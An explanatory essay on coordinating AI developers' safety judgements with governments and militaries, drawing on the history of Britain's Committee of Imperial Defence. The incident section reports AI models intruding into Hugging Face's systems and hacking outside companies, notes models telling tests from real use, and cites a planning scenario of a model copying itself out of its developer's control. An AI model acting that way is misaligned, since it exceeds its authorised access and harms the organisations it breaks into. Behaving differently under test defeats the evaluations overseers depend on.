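# Coordinating AI developers' safety judgements with governments and militaries

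## What are AI safety judgements, and who makes them?

An AI safety judgement is a decision about the danger an AI model poses and what to do about it. It may concern what the model can do, whether its developer may release it, what its users may do with it, or how to respond when it misbehaves. Three parties make these decisions. Frontier developers are companies, such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, that build the most capable general-purpose models. Civilian governments test models, regulate trade in them and defend public computer networks. Armed forces want to use the models and have to plan for enemies who also have them.

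The three often disagree, and sometimes two parts of the same government do too. In March 2026 the US defence department designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk in a dispute over military use of its models. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* points out that the Commerce Department meanwhile kept an agreement to test the company's models before release.

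A coordinating body is a standing committee or office in which organisations with separate powers share information, plan or decide together. Governments have used such bodies for more than a century to coordinate political and military planning, with mixed results. How much such a body could do for AI depends on who has the information and who has the power, and these are often different people.

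### Four kinds of judgement

| Judgement | Who has the best information | Who has the power (US) |
|---|---|---|
| What a model can do | The developer; governments know more about threats | The developer for its own purposes; the director of the National Security Agency for the official cyber designation |
| Whether it may be released | The developer | The developer by default; the Commerce Department through export controls |
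| What uses are allowed | The customer | The developer through its terms and technical limits; the customer through its choice of supplier |
| What to do after an incident | Victim and developer, each in part | The developer over the model; government agencies over their own networks |

Evaluations are structured tests of a model's abilities, weaknesses and likely effects. Testers might ask the model to break into a practice network and count how often it succeeds, or try to talk it out of its safeguards, which is known as red teaming. Developers can run evaluations earlier and more thoroughly than anyone else. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), from the World Internet Conference, a China-based international forum, says developers have the most direct knowledge of how models are built, tested and released.

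Judgements based on direct knowledge can still be wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evaluation gap" in which pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Models have also become better at distinguishing tests from real use, so testers can miss a dangerous ability.

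Governments have intelligence on hostile states and can see which public systems are exposed. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, also calls for a classified US government benchmark of models' cyber abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's electronic intelligence agency, decides which models pass the threshold and become "covered frontier models". Officials share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company may not know how close its model is to the threshold, even if it knows the model better than anyone else does.

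The developer first decides whether to release a model. Most leading companies have a developer safety framework, a document describing how the company will manage severe risks as its models improve. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* traces the idea to 2023, when METR, a non-profit evaluator, introduced it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. Usually, if an evaluation shows that a model has reached a set level of ability, the company must add stronger safeguards, and a named group of people must withhold the model until the safeguards are in place. These frameworks remain largely voluntary, though OpenAI (2026) has published a second one to show how its practices fit Californian and European law.

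Companies sometimes delay or restrict their own models. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the initial training of its latest model by at least six weeks, according to the Associated Press story on WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes Amodei describing a separate pause on general release until the company had improved its misuse classifiers, the programs that detect and block harmful requests. Anthropic had also limited its own staff's use of one model. Such internal limits matter because a company may use a stronger model internally than any it sells, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) identifies internal use as an area where regulators lack basic information.

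Formally, the US government has little say over release. The June order makes pre-release testing voluntary and rules out using it to create a licence requirement. Ten days after Trump signed it, the Commerce Department used export controls to order Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, reportedly with as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone, and Fable 5 did not return worldwide for nineteen days. In this case the government was more cautious than the developer. Anthropic replied that other models already on sale could do what had alarmed officials, and more than a hundred cybersecurity leaders agreed, the Atlantic Council reports. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) calls the arrangement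 a de facto licensing system. Neither governments nor developers can do much once a model's weights, the numbers that make it work, have been published, because nobody can recall the copies.

Judgements about permitted uses depend on information that the customer holds. A use restriction is a contractual or technical limit that a developer places on what a customer may do with its model, such as a clause against mass domestic surveillance or a filter that blocks requests for attack code. The developer can usually watch for breaches when the model runs on its own servers. It may see very little when the customer runs the model on a classified network, which carries secret information, is separate from the public internet and admits only people with security clearance. States are reluctant to disclose where they use AI in diplomacy and security, as *The Foreign Policy AI Evaluation Gap* (2026)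 observes, and the public debate on safety lacks that information. Even the long World Internet Conference report leaves out military applications. Its general principle is that responsibility should follow actual control over models, permissions and applications. For a military model, that principle would divide responsibility between the developer, which shaped the model's behaviour, and the armed forces, which choose the task.

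A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 directs security agencies to work with industry to give agency staff broad access to the most advanced models, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

After an incident, meaning an event in which an AI system causes harm such as injury, damage or a breach of rights, nobody has all the facts at first. In July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, detected an intruder in its data-processing systems. A week later OpenAI announced that the intruder was its own AI. Hugging Face had traces of the break-in, while OpenAI had records of its system's actions. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists several such cases. Anthropic's staff reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that the company's model Claude had hacked three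 organisations. Google disclosed in September, after an inquiry from the *Wall Street Journal*, that its model had broken into three companies in May.

The power to respond to an incident is just as scattered. A developer can restrict a model that it hosts. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber agency, can issue binding directives to other civilian agencies about their own systems, but not to developers or the Pentagon. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that developers' frameworks focus on preventing incidents and neglect what happens when prevention fails, so the people involved would first have the critical conversations during a crisis.

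### Advisory and executive bodies

A committee of these parties could be advisory or executive. An advisory committee makes recommendations, and its members' organisations keep all their own powers. An executive committee makes decisions that bind those organisations. Suppose a committee of developers, civilian officials and military officers concludes that a model's release should be delayed by eight weeks. If the committee is advisory, the developer may still release the model the next day, and the only consequence would be a loss of trust. If it is executive, the developer would breach a duty by releasing the model early.

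A president can order two departments to follow a committee's ruling because both answer to the president. But a company answers to its board, its contracts and the law, so an executive body that included developers would need a statute or a signed agreement to make its rulings binding on them. Consultation is weaker than either arrangement. When the NSA director designates a covered frontier model, the director must consult the head of CISA and several White House officials but still decides alone.

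Either sort of body needs a secretariat, the permanent staff that prepares the committee's papers, records its conclusions and follows them up. These staff have influence, because whoever drafts a paper largely settles which options the members discuss. Written conclusions make it less likely that members will leave with different ideas of what they agreed, and following up shows whether anyone acted on them.

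### Four jobs for a coordinating body

The most modest job is sharing information, where members tell one another what they have found and then act separately. Trump's June order gave the Treasury the task of forming a clearinghouse of roughly this kind, in which agencies, AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure pool their work on software flaws. The clearinghouse goes a little further than sharing because it is also meant to set priorities for patching the flaws. Companies fear that shared information will leak to competitors, and the Congressional Research Service warns that a central store of model details and threat data would itself attract attackers.

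Agreeing on an assessment is harder, because members have to accept a common interpretation of the evidence. The same model can look safe under one set of tests and dangerous under another. Nuclear safety officials handle a similar problem with a standard vocabulary for classifying incidents. Mengesha cites this as an example to follow because it lets people in different organisations interpret a report quickly without arguing over terms. AI has no settled equivalent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the United States still lacks a settled definition of a reportable incident. The same commentary shows that an assessment may not determine the decision that follows. It examines a proposed framework under which CAISI, the Commerce Department's model-testing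 centre (CAISSI since autumn 2026), would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway.

A joint planning body gets its members to decide in advance what each will do. Mengesha proposes a public registry for this. An independent panel would write scenarios, such as a model that copies itself out of a company's control. Developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and agencies would each file an "if-then" plan stating the threshold that would make them act, what they would do and the resources set aside for it. The registry's staff would then look for gaps and conflicts. Part of the argument rests on experiments with climate games, in which players must together contribute enough to avoid a catastrophe. When players do not know how much is needed, cooperation collapses even among those who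 want it, because each doubts that the others will contribute. Published intentions might reduce that doubt. But Mengesha concedes that companies have reasons to stay vague, since ambiguity preserves bargaining power and a trigger set too low produces false alarms. Armed forces presumably have stronger reasons still, since a filed plan could leak.

Making binding decisions is the most ambitious job, and only an executive body can do it. Members give up some of their power for this job, while for the other three jobs they give up secrecy, a private opinion or some freedom of manoeuvre.

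### An invented example

Suppose a developer finishes a model in March, and in two weeks of testing the model finds 4,000 serious flaws in software that hospitals, banks and power companies use, and writes working attacks for several hundred of them. The scale is realistic. R&D World's *Why Washington wants a 30-day look at frontier AI before it ships* (2026) reports that Anthropic's Mythos flagged more than 10,000 critical or high-severity flaws across about 50 partner organisations.

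The developer wants to delay release by ten weeks. Its testers bypassed the safeguards in an afternoon, and the developer knows better than anyone how weak they are. If criminals use the model to shut down a hospital, customers and courts will blame the developer.

The military wants the model immediately, on its own classified network. It runs much of the same software and wants to find the security flaws before an enemy does, and to exploit some of them itself. MeriTalk's *Federal Officials* reports that Paul Lyons, a senior Pentagon cyber official, said in May 2026 that such models would fundamentally change warfare, and that administration officials at the same event expected adversaries to obtain similar ones. An officer who believes this would consider ten weeks a large part of a short lead over those adversaries.

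The civilian cyber agency wants six months before the public gets the model. A model can find a flaw in minutes, but the software's maker has to confirm it, then write and test a patch. A user such as a hospital then has to install the patch on a machine it may not be able to switch off. In Broadband Breakfast's *Gatekeeping by AI Frontier Labs Could Leave Critical Infrastructure Exposed* (2026), Amy Robertson of the defence contractor MITRE said that the real 30-day review period may be long enough to identify some of the worst problems but is too short to build a defence against them.

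Each of the three is right about the danger it can see, and much of their disagreement is about timing. The developer's delay applies to the public release, so the agency could still receive the list of flaws in the first week, which requires only sharing information. How long to delay the public release depends on an assessment of when a rival state will have an equally good model. If that will take four months, the last two months of the agency's six-month delay would protect hospitals from ordinary criminals but not from the rival. If it will take a year, a six-month delay looks reasonable. (At the same Broadband Breakfast event, Daniel Castro, who heads a Washington technology think tank, estimated that China was three to six months behind.) If the three agreed on a figure, they could plan a sequence: send the flaws to the software makers, then give the military access to scan its own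 systems, then release the model publicly once the safeguards hold and patches for the worst flaws are out.

Suppose that the military, once it has the model, finds forty more flaws and wants to keep them for use against an adversary. The agency would want them patched because hospitals run the same software, and the developer's terms require customers to report what they find. No timetable can satisfy everyone, since the patch that protects hospitals would also protect the adversary's network. An advisory body could recommend disclosure, but the military could decline or not mention the flaws. The agency would go on telling hospitals that they were safe while the military prepared attacks that depended on the same flaws staying unpatched. The state would then have a divided strategy, in which two of its parts prepare for incompatible courses of action. An executive body could order the military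 to hand over the flaws, but its other members would first need a way to learn that the flaws existed.

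## How did Britain's Committee of Imperial Defence work, and why did it leave two war plans?

British ministers, generals and admirals discussed defence in the Committee of Imperial Defence from 1902 to 1939, but the Committee could only advise. The prime minister normally took the chair, the heads of the army and navy sat as members, and a small permanent staff kept the papers. The Committee prepared Britain's civilian departments well for the First World War, but it did much less for strategy. In August 1911, when war with Germany seemed close, the army told the Committee that it planned to fight in France beside the French, while the navy wanted to keep the troops on ships and land them on the German coast. The government did not formally choose between these plans until it was at war three years later.

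### Balfour's committee

Arthur Balfour became prime minister in the summer of 1902, just after the British army had performed badly in the Boer War. He concluded that the War Office, which ran the army, and the Admiralty, which ran the navy, had to plan together, and that a Cabinet of civilians could not judge their plans unaided. In December 1902 he remade the Cabinet's existing Defence Committee, which had never done much. Nicholas d'Ombrain (1965) points out in *The Evolution of British Defence Strategy 1904-1914* that the new Committee made the professional heads of both services full members, whereas officers had previously attended only as advisers. Balfour told the House of Commons in March 1903 that the Committee should survey the empire's military needs as a whole, so that ministers would not face the big questions for the first time in a crisis.

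The prime minister was formally the only permanent member and could summon anyone else, but in practice the same people usually attended. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Minutes of 109th Meeting, March 24, 1911* (1911) list Herbert Asquith, prime minister since 1908, in the chair, with the ministers for the army, the navy, the colonies and home affairs. Also present were four generals, two admirals, the senior official of the Foreign Office, the secretary and Viscount Esher, whom Balfour had brought in as the king's representative.

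In February 1904 Balfour told the Cabinet that the Committee was "consultative, not executive" and could not set policy for the Cabinet or give directions to the army or the navy. Each minister answered to Parliament for a department and the Cabinet answered for policy as a whole, so a mixed committee that gave orders would have interfered with both responsibilities. The limit also made the departments more willing to accept the Committee. Its advice was still influential, because the prime minister had usually heard the argument and agreed with the result. Asquith later said he could recall few cases, if any, in which the Cabinet had overruled the Committee.

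The drawback was that everything depended on how much the prime minister cared. By d'Ombrain's count the Committee met 82 times in the three years to December 1905, and 43 of those meetings dealt wholly or partly with the defence of India. In the three years between Asquith's arrival and the crisis of 1911 it met 14 times. Asquith kept the discussion to the point, but d'Ombrain finds almost nothing in the minutes that he added to it. (The comparison flatters Balfour a little, since much of the work under Asquith went on in sub-committees, which the count leaves out.)

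At first nobody had the job of taking the Committee's conclusions to the people who could act on them. Balfour added a secretariat in 1904, as Esher's inquiry into the War Office had recommended. Its first head, Sir George Clarke, wanted to make sure that departments did what the Committee had agreed. Balfour lost office in December 1905. Early in 1906 Clarke wrote to him that the Committee's first meeting under the new prime minister, Sir Henry Campbell-Bannerman, had gone quite well but reached no definite conclusions. The army and navy wanted to settle their own affairs. Campbell-Bannerman gave Clarke no support against them, and Clarke resigned in 1907.

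Rear-Admiral Sir Charles Ottley succeeded Clarke. Maurice Hankey, an officer of the Royal Marines, joined as naval assistant secretary in 1908, took over from Ottley in 1912 and held the post for twenty-six years, under six prime ministers. No minister or service chief remembered nearly as much of what the Committee had discussed, but Hankey had no more power than Clarke to make a department obey.

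A department could reject one of the Committee's conclusions for years. In 1908, after a months-long inquiry, the Committee concluded that the army at home should be able to deal with 70,000 invaders, so that an enemy would have to send a force too large to slip past the fleet. The Admiralty thought the figure wrong. According to the Committee's minutes, it still said so in March 1911 and suggested reopening the question. Asquith replied that the conclusions did not represent the precise views of any department but were the considered opinion of the government. The Admiralty agreed to let a paper based on them go out but did not change its view.

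### The War Book

In July 1911 Winston Churchill, then home secretary, learned at a garden party that a few London policemen were guarding the navy's reserves of cordite, the explosive that fired its guns. He telephoned the Admiralty to ask for marines, but the admiral on duty refused because guarding the stores was not the Admiralty's responsibility. The War Office sent infantry that night.

The Committee was good at finding gaps of this kind. It gave most of the detailed work to sub-committees, which brought together whoever knew the subject. One, set up in July 1910 to prepare for a conference with Canada, Australia and the other self-governing dominions, included ministers, two admirals, a general and officials from the Colonial and Foreign Offices. Another spent two years on the law of trading with an enemy. Others worked on censorship, the control of railways and ports, and state insurance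 for merchant ships and their cargoes in wartime. The government adopted the insurance scheme forty-eight hours before the fighting started.

The War Book collected the results. When Hankey returned from leave in the autumn of 1909, he found the Committee running short of work and wrote a memorandum whose proposals included a single book listing everything the government would have to do when war threatened. Ottley passed the memorandum to Viscount Haldane, the minister for the army, who liked it. Asquith read it but did nothing at first. Haldane kept pressing, and compilation began in 1910. The first edition appeared in 1912, and officials revised the book every year.

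Officials compiled the War Book in stages. A sub-committee first worked out what would have to be done in one area of national life, for example to seize enemy merchant ships in British ports. Its conclusion then became an instruction to a particular department. Where the action needed legal authority, officials drafted the order beforehand. The government printer kept the drafts set in type, and copies travelled with the king, who would have to approve them. In *Pre-war Military Planning (Great Britain)* (1914-1918-online, 2018), Hew Strachan stresses the book's economic side, which set out the legal and financial steps for stopping German trade and blockading the neutral ports that served Germany. He calls the book the nearest thing Britain had to a naval war plan in 1914.

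On 29 July 1914 army units received notice of the "precautionary period", the stage before war. Departments opened their instructions and carried them out. Asquith later wrote that they did so without hitch, friction or delay. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but d'Ombrain, who criticises him severely almost everywhere else, largely agrees. He accepts that officials could hardly have prepared the War Book or put it into operation better, given how few of them understood what kind of war was coming.

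He then asks what use so much detail was when nobody had settled the strategy it was supposed to serve. This seems a little unfair, since Britain would have needed the War Book's plans for censors and ship insurance under any strategy. But the distinction does explain why the Committee managed to produce the War Book and failed to settle strategy. Each entry in the book gave a department a task within its own powers, which rarely harmed another department's interests. Settling strategy meant deciding whether to send the army where the generals wanted or where the admirals wanted, so one side had to lose.

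### Plans made outside the Committee

Britain and France settled their colonial quarrels in 1904 in an agreement known as the Entente. Germany tested it the following year by challenging France over Morocco. From the winter of 1905-06 until May 1906, British and French staff officers discussed how a British force might fight beside the French army. The foreign secretary, Sir Edward Grey, supported the talks but insisted that they must not compromise British neutrality. The officers held the talks outside the Committee, and most of the Cabinet did not learn of them until 1911.

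These first conversations were fairly tentative. In January 1906 the army's director of military operations wrote that Britain might fight Germany alongside France, but he also considered six other options, including war with Russia. That changed in August 1910, when Brigadier-General Henry Wilson took over the post. Wilson admired the French and had friends in their army. He calculated that Britain's six regular divisions could tip the balance between France and Germany, and began planning to ship them across the Channel and place them on the left of the French line.

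Philips (2025), in *Civil military cooperation*, describes how successive directors had drawn up such schemes for six years within the military alone. A workable plan needed outsiders' help, because moving an industrial army meant carrying enormous quantities of men, munitions and equipment by land and sea. *A fruitful collaboration*, a study of Wilson's work with the railways, therefore disputes histories that treat the finished scheme as almost his alone. By 1911, one of Britain's possible strategies had railway timetables and a foreign partner, though the Committee had never properly compared it with the alternatives.

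The government maintained that the talks bound nobody. In a note of May 1912, cited in K. M. Wilson's *To the western front* (1977), Grey wrote that they committed neither government to go to war and only allowed the two armies and navies to cooperate at short notice if their governments chose to. Esher thought Britain was already "absolutely compromised". Julian Corbett, a naval historian who worked on an official report about the opening of the war, complained in November 1914 that the arrangements with the French had "fettered our freedom of action". Grey and Corbett could both have been right, because the talks created no legal duty to fight, but once the army had prepared only one way of fighting, it would be hard to choose another in the first week of a war.

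The navy was at least as secretive. Clemmesen (2014), in *The Royal Navy North Sea War Plan 1907-1914*, describes two failed attempts at joint planning. In 1905 a naval planner, Captain George Ballard, exchanged letters with two army officers until their superiors apparently stopped them, because the army's leaders wanted an independent role on the continent. Two years later officers from both services began to discuss landings in the Danish islands. By December 1908 the head of the army had decided that the risks outweighed the benefits. Admiral Sir John Fisher, who as First Sea Lord was the navy's professional head, then ended the discussion. He thought the army could not keep his war plans secret.

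In 1909 ministers had a chance to insist on seeing naval plans. Admiral Lord Charles Beresford, who had commanded the Channel Fleet, complained publicly that the Admiralty had never given him any. Asquith, the prime minister, and four Cabinet colleagues investigated this and his other charges as a sub-committee of the Committee of Imperial Defence, meeting fifteen times between April and July. McLay suggests that the inquiry suited Asquith, who was inclined to procrastinate, because it quietened the critics while putting off decisive action. That December, according to Esher, the incoming First Sea Lord, Admiral Sir Arthur Wilson, could not see what the Committee had to do with planning naval and military operations. He thought the heads of the two services should arrange them between themselves.

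D'Ombrain argues that both services accepted cooperation in principle, but each took it to mean controlling the other. The Admiralty expected the Committee to explain to the army what the navy needed from it. The army, which had little to lose after South Africa, used the Committee to win a larger role. D'Ombrain argues that the admirals became obstructive once they saw ministers moving towards the army's view, whereas historians had usually blamed the Admiralty for refusing to cooperate. He clearly sympathises with the navy, as he considers naval supremacy the natural policy for an island. But Clemmesen's two episodes support the more limited point that each service broke off talks when they threatened its independence.

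### The meeting of 23 August 1911

In the Agadir crisis of summer 1911, France and Germany quarrelled over Morocco again, and Britain prepared to support France. Asquith called a special meeting of the Committee for 23 August, in great secrecy, after Parliament had risen and most ministers had left London. The National Archives' *Minutes of 114th Meeting* (1911) cover four subjects: what to do if Britain intervened in a European war, the military situation if France and Germany fought, the navy's criticism of the army's proposals, and the navy's own policy.

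Asquith invited Grey, Haldane, navy minister Reginald McKenna and chancellor of the exchequer David Lloyd George. He also invited Churchill, although the Home Office had no direct concern with the matter. The principal officers of both services attended. Asquith left out several ministers who were likely to object to a war on the continent, among them Lord Morley and Lewis Harcourt, the colonial secretary, who had sat with the Committee in March. Esher, who usually attended, was also absent. This selection allowed frank discussion of a campaign in France, but the group could not speak for the Cabinet.

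General Wilson presented the army's case in the morning. He said Germany would send almost four-fifths of its strength against France and swing its right wing through Belgium, around the French frontier fortresses. He expected 110 German divisions to face 85 French ones. He argued that if Britain sent its six divisions to the French left as soon as war broke out, the French would have a good chance of stopping the first major attack, partly because their soldiers would know they were not fighting alone.

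McKenna suggested that any British force should serve under French command. Weapons and Warfare, a military history website, quotes the minutes as recording that Churchill "dissented emphatically", arguing that the moral effect of British help would vanish if the army merged with the French. General Wilson also protested. The website raises the possibility that McKenna made the suggestion because he knew the generals would hate it.

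Churchill also doubted the army's optimism about France. Most of the army's information came from French officers, and its planners badly wanted to fight beside them. Ten days earlier, his paper for the Committee had predicted that the Germans would have driven the French back towards Paris by the twentieth day, and that by the fortieth Germany would be stretched to its limit and the French might have their chance. He proposed gathering a British force of 290,000, including troops from India, behind the French left. Events in 1914 followed his timetable closely. He had no army or navy plan to defend, which may have made it easier for him to question both.

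After lunch Admiral Wilson put the navy's case. He proposed to blockade the whole German North Sea coast and land troops at points along it, so that Germany would have to keep soldiers at home instead of sending them into France. (Strachan places the proposed landings in the Baltic.) The Admiralty argued that the small British army would disappear among the huge forces on the continent and would draw off more Germans if it stayed on ships, ready to strike. Wilson explained the principle of his plan but withheld the details. The generals attacked it fiercely, and the two services disagreed even about how the landings would work.

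David Morgan-Owen reports on Defence-in-Depth, a blog by defence scholars, that General Wilson predictably called the admiral's performance pitiful and that Asquith thought the plan "puerile" and "wholly impracticable". In September Asquith wrote to Haldane, in a letter that K. M. Wilson cites, that the War Office's arguments against it were, "of course, conclusive". Fisher had worried as early as 1903 that the better advocate would win such disputes, and had asked Balfour whether the new Committee would bring the "triumph of the ablest representatives and not of the most necessitous Service". The army had certainly sent the abler representative, but that didn't show it had the better strategy, and the meeting ended without a decision.

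### What the meeting changed

Haldane told Asquith that he would leave the War Office unless the Admiralty agreed to work with the army's plans and set up a proper staff to draw up its own. Asquith moved Churchill to the Admiralty in October. Admiral Wilson opposed a staff and retired, and Churchill created one in January 1912.

Strachan judges that the new naval staff never fulfilled its promise. Its chief was not the First Sea Lord, who commanded the navy's professional loyalty, and the staff had no place on the Board of Admiralty, which ran the service. The Committee of Imperial Defence's *Minutes of the 121st Meeting, January 7, 1913* (1913) show the chief of staff attending, so he could sit with the prime minister but not on the board that would have to adopt his plans. By 1913 the staff had given up the idea of blockading the German coast at close range and had decided instead to close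 the exits from the North Sea, between Orkney and Norway and in the Channel. Even so, Strachan finds no settled naval war plan in 1914.

The ministers whom Asquith had left out soon heard of the meeting, and within days members of the government were exchanging letters about it. In November the Cabinet resolved that staff talks must not commit the country to intervene, and that officers needed its approval before discussing joint action with a foreign power. The Cabinet did not stop the planning and still did not choose between the two strategies.

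The army was not quite sure of its own plan either. A week after the meeting, Churchill asked General Wilson whether the whole force should go to Antwerp, on the coastal side of the German advance, if Belgium became an ally. The idea interested Wilson, who hoped that British and Belgian troops together might draw ten or more German divisions away from the main battle. The historian K. M. Wilson traces the question through several drafts from that autumn. In September General Wilson also wrote a long paper on the military and political situation. He believed that the head of the army neither read it nor let anyone circulate it. The Committee received it only after the next head of the army, Sir John French, had it printed in 1912.

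### The choice in August 1914

In 1914 the navy acted before the army. On 26 July the First Sea Lord stopped the fleet from dispersing after exercises, without waiting for the Cabinet's approval. General Wilson had planned for the army to mobilise on the same day as the French, but the army mobilised only after Britain's ultimatum to Germany had expired.

On 5 August, with Britain already at war, Asquith assembled a war council of ministers and officers to decide where the army should go. The question was still open, though it might have seemed settled since 1911. Sir John French, who was to command the force, revived the idea of sending it to Antwerp, where it could act independently of the French. The navy replied that it could not protect ships so far north. According to K. M. Wilson, French and Douglas Haig, another senior general, both had some doubts about crossing immediately rather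 than waiting some months.

The council chose France because nobody had another plan ready and the navy's objection ruled out the Antwerp scheme. General Wilson had based his calculations on six divisions, but the army initially sent only four, with fewer than 100,000 men. Asquith reassured the Cabinet on 6 August that the troops could always retreat to the sea. As late as 12 August, General Wilson was claiming that the council had agreed where in France the force would assemble, but K. M. Wilson says it had not.

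### Did the Committee settle strategy in 1911?

Hankey wrote in later life that there was "no doubt" the army would have gone to France if war had broken out in the summer of 1911. On that reading, the Committee had done its job, and the government merely carried out its conclusion in August 1914. Hankey also rejected any charge that Asquith's government lacked a policy or had failed to investigate one thoroughly.

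Few historians who have since examined the records accept this. Morgan-Owen notes that Hankey's account differs from Hankey's own views at the time. Strachan concedes that in 1910 the army began serious planning for a war in France, but argues that the general staff's ideas did not yet determine British policy, which still rested mainly on the navy. Fighting on the continent beside the French became policy only after war had begun. D'Ombrain refers anyone who believes in Asquith's policy to the days from 4 to 12 August 1914.

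The evidence of those days is hard to reconcile with Hankey's version, because generals who thought ministers had fixed the strategy three years earlier would hardly have proposed Antwerp or a delay of several months. Morgan-Owen suggests that the meeting mattered in another way. Admiral Wilson's poor showing cut short the discussion of landings on the German coast, so ministers in 1914 turned to the option that had seemed most convincing in 1911. Meanwhile, the army went on refining its timetables with the French. By 1914 the government had very few options, though in theory it was still free to choose.

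Historians disagree more about whose fault this was. D'Ombrain mostly blames Asquith, because only the prime minister had the authority to make both services follow one policy. Morgan-Owen thinks ministers hesitated because both options were unattractive. Sending the army to France would tie Britain to a continental war, while keeping it out of France risked abandoning the French and letting Germany dominate Europe, which Britain had supported the Entente to prevent. If he is right, ministers might still have put off the choice even if a stronger chairman or a better naval staff had made it clearer.

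### Was the naval plan as bad as it looked?

Admiral Wilson's plan has a poor reputation largely because mines, torpedoes and submarines had made it dangerous by 1914 to keep ships close to an enemy harbour. His critics thought he was an old sailor who had not noticed this change. Morgan-Owen answers them in *Cooked up in the Dinner Hour?* (2015), whose title comes from Hankey's joke about how the plan originated, and in a shorter account on Defence-in-Depth.

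The case rests on what submarines could do in 1911. British intelligence estimated that Germany had no more than ten, some of them early prototypes. Submarines of the time were slow and vulnerable on the surface, and the Royal Navy sent destroyers and cruisers to protect its own. Exercises that summer suggested that watching the enemy coast closely was the best way to find and destroy them. Fisher had commissioned extensive plans for a similar blockade in 1909. Churchill, one of the plan's fiercest critics in 1911, wanted to revive its main features when he ran the Admiralty in 1914-15. The government also still took Admiral Wilson seriously after he retired. His criticism of a technical report on airships impressed the Committee around the end of 1912, and the Admiralty then asked him to discuss the subject further.

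Clemmesen goes further and finds a fairly coherent naval idea running from 1907 to 1914. In a 1907 memorandum, Admiral Wilson proposed luring the German fleet out of harbour and catching it at sea, with destroyers and cruisers reporting by wireless. But he also wrote that nobody could watch the German bases closely enough to stop destroyers and minelayers slipping past at night, which is hard to reconcile with the close blockade of 1911. Strachan instead sees a collection of options that never became a plan. Officers disagreed about whether a blockade should serve to provoke a battle or a battle should serve to tighten the blockade, and about how much trade a blockade could stop.

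Later events also made it tempting to conclude that the pre-war Admiralty had been incompetent. Buckey (2013), in *Forging the Shaft of the Spear of Victory*, points out that the navy never won the great battle people had expected, and that the public could see the army's sacrifices in France more easily than the slow damage the navy did to German trade.

Morgan-Owen's technical defence of the plan is persuasive for 1911, but less so for later years, as submarines improved. The plan was still flawed as a joint operation, because the landings needed soldiers and Admiral Wilson had made no effort to ask the War Office whether they were practicable. He had also failed to explain his ideas well enough for ministers to judge them fairly, and the Committee had no technical staff of its own who could have explained them for him.

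### Repairs between the wars

When the Committee resumed its peacetime work after the First World War, Britain had a third service, the Royal Air Force. In 1923 the government set up a Chiefs of Staff sub-committee, in which the professional heads of the army, navy and air force met to advise on defence as a whole. Generals and admirals who disagreed as sharply as the two Wilsons would now have to argue with each other before they brought their plans to ministers. However, one of the three chiefs had to chair the sub-committee while still running his own service. The government did not appoint an independent chairman until 1956.

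In 1936, as Britain rearmed against Germany, the government appointed a Minister for Co-ordination of Defence but gave him no department. The ministers for the army, navy and air force kept their departments and their seats in the Cabinet, so he had to coordinate colleagues who controlled all the forces. The government suspended the Committee when war broke out in 1939 and abolished the minister's post in April 1940. A month later Churchill became prime minister and also made himself Minister of Defence.

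## Did other countries' defence councils produce a single strategy?

Japan, Russia and the United States created bodies to coordinate their armies and navies in the first half of the twentieth century, but none of those bodies produced a lasting single strategy. Germany had no such body before 1914, and its army and navy planned separately. The United States eventually came closer to a single strategy than the others, but only after a 1986 law changed both who commanded its forces and who advised the president.

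| Body | Who sat | Who chaired | Who could break a deadlock | What came out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japan: Liaison Conference, from 1937 | Prime minister, foreign minister, army and navy ministers, both chiefs of staff | Nobody with authority over the rest | Nobody in practice | Policies that combined both services' aims |
| Russia: Council of State Defence, 1905-09 | Ministers and senior officers of both services | Grand Duke Nikolai Nikolaevich, until 1908 | The tsar | Some army reforms, no common plan |
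| Germany before 1914 | No council | Nobody | The Kaiser | Separate army and navy plans |
| US: Joint Board, from 1903 | Senior officers of both services | Admiral George Dewey, until 1917 | The president | Joint war plans with little force behind them |
| US: National Security Council, 1947 | President, secretaries of state and defence, heads of the service departments | The president | The president | Advice on policy, while the services went on quarrelling |
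| US: Joint Chiefs of Staff, after 1986 | Heads of the services and a chairman | The chairman | The president or the secretary of defence | One commander for each campaign |

### Japan's two enemies

After defeating Russia in 1905, Japan had to decide what its enlarged forces were for, and the emperor approved an Imperial Defence Policy in 1907. *Shift of Emphasis in National Policy from Political to Military Strategy*, one of a series of studies that former Japanese officers wrote for the US Army after 1945, dates the policy to 1909 and describes it as broad and vague. The policy's drafters named Russia and the United States as the most likely enemies and advised fighting only one country at a time. The army insisted that Russia was the greater danger, while the navy insisted it was the United States. Every attempt at a major revision failed because the two general staffs could not agree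 on priorities, so each year they drew up plans against both countries.

Each service's choice of enemy also supported its budget request. The army asked for 25 peacetime divisions, which would be most useful against Russia on the Asian mainland, and the navy asked for eight battleships and eight armoured cruisers.

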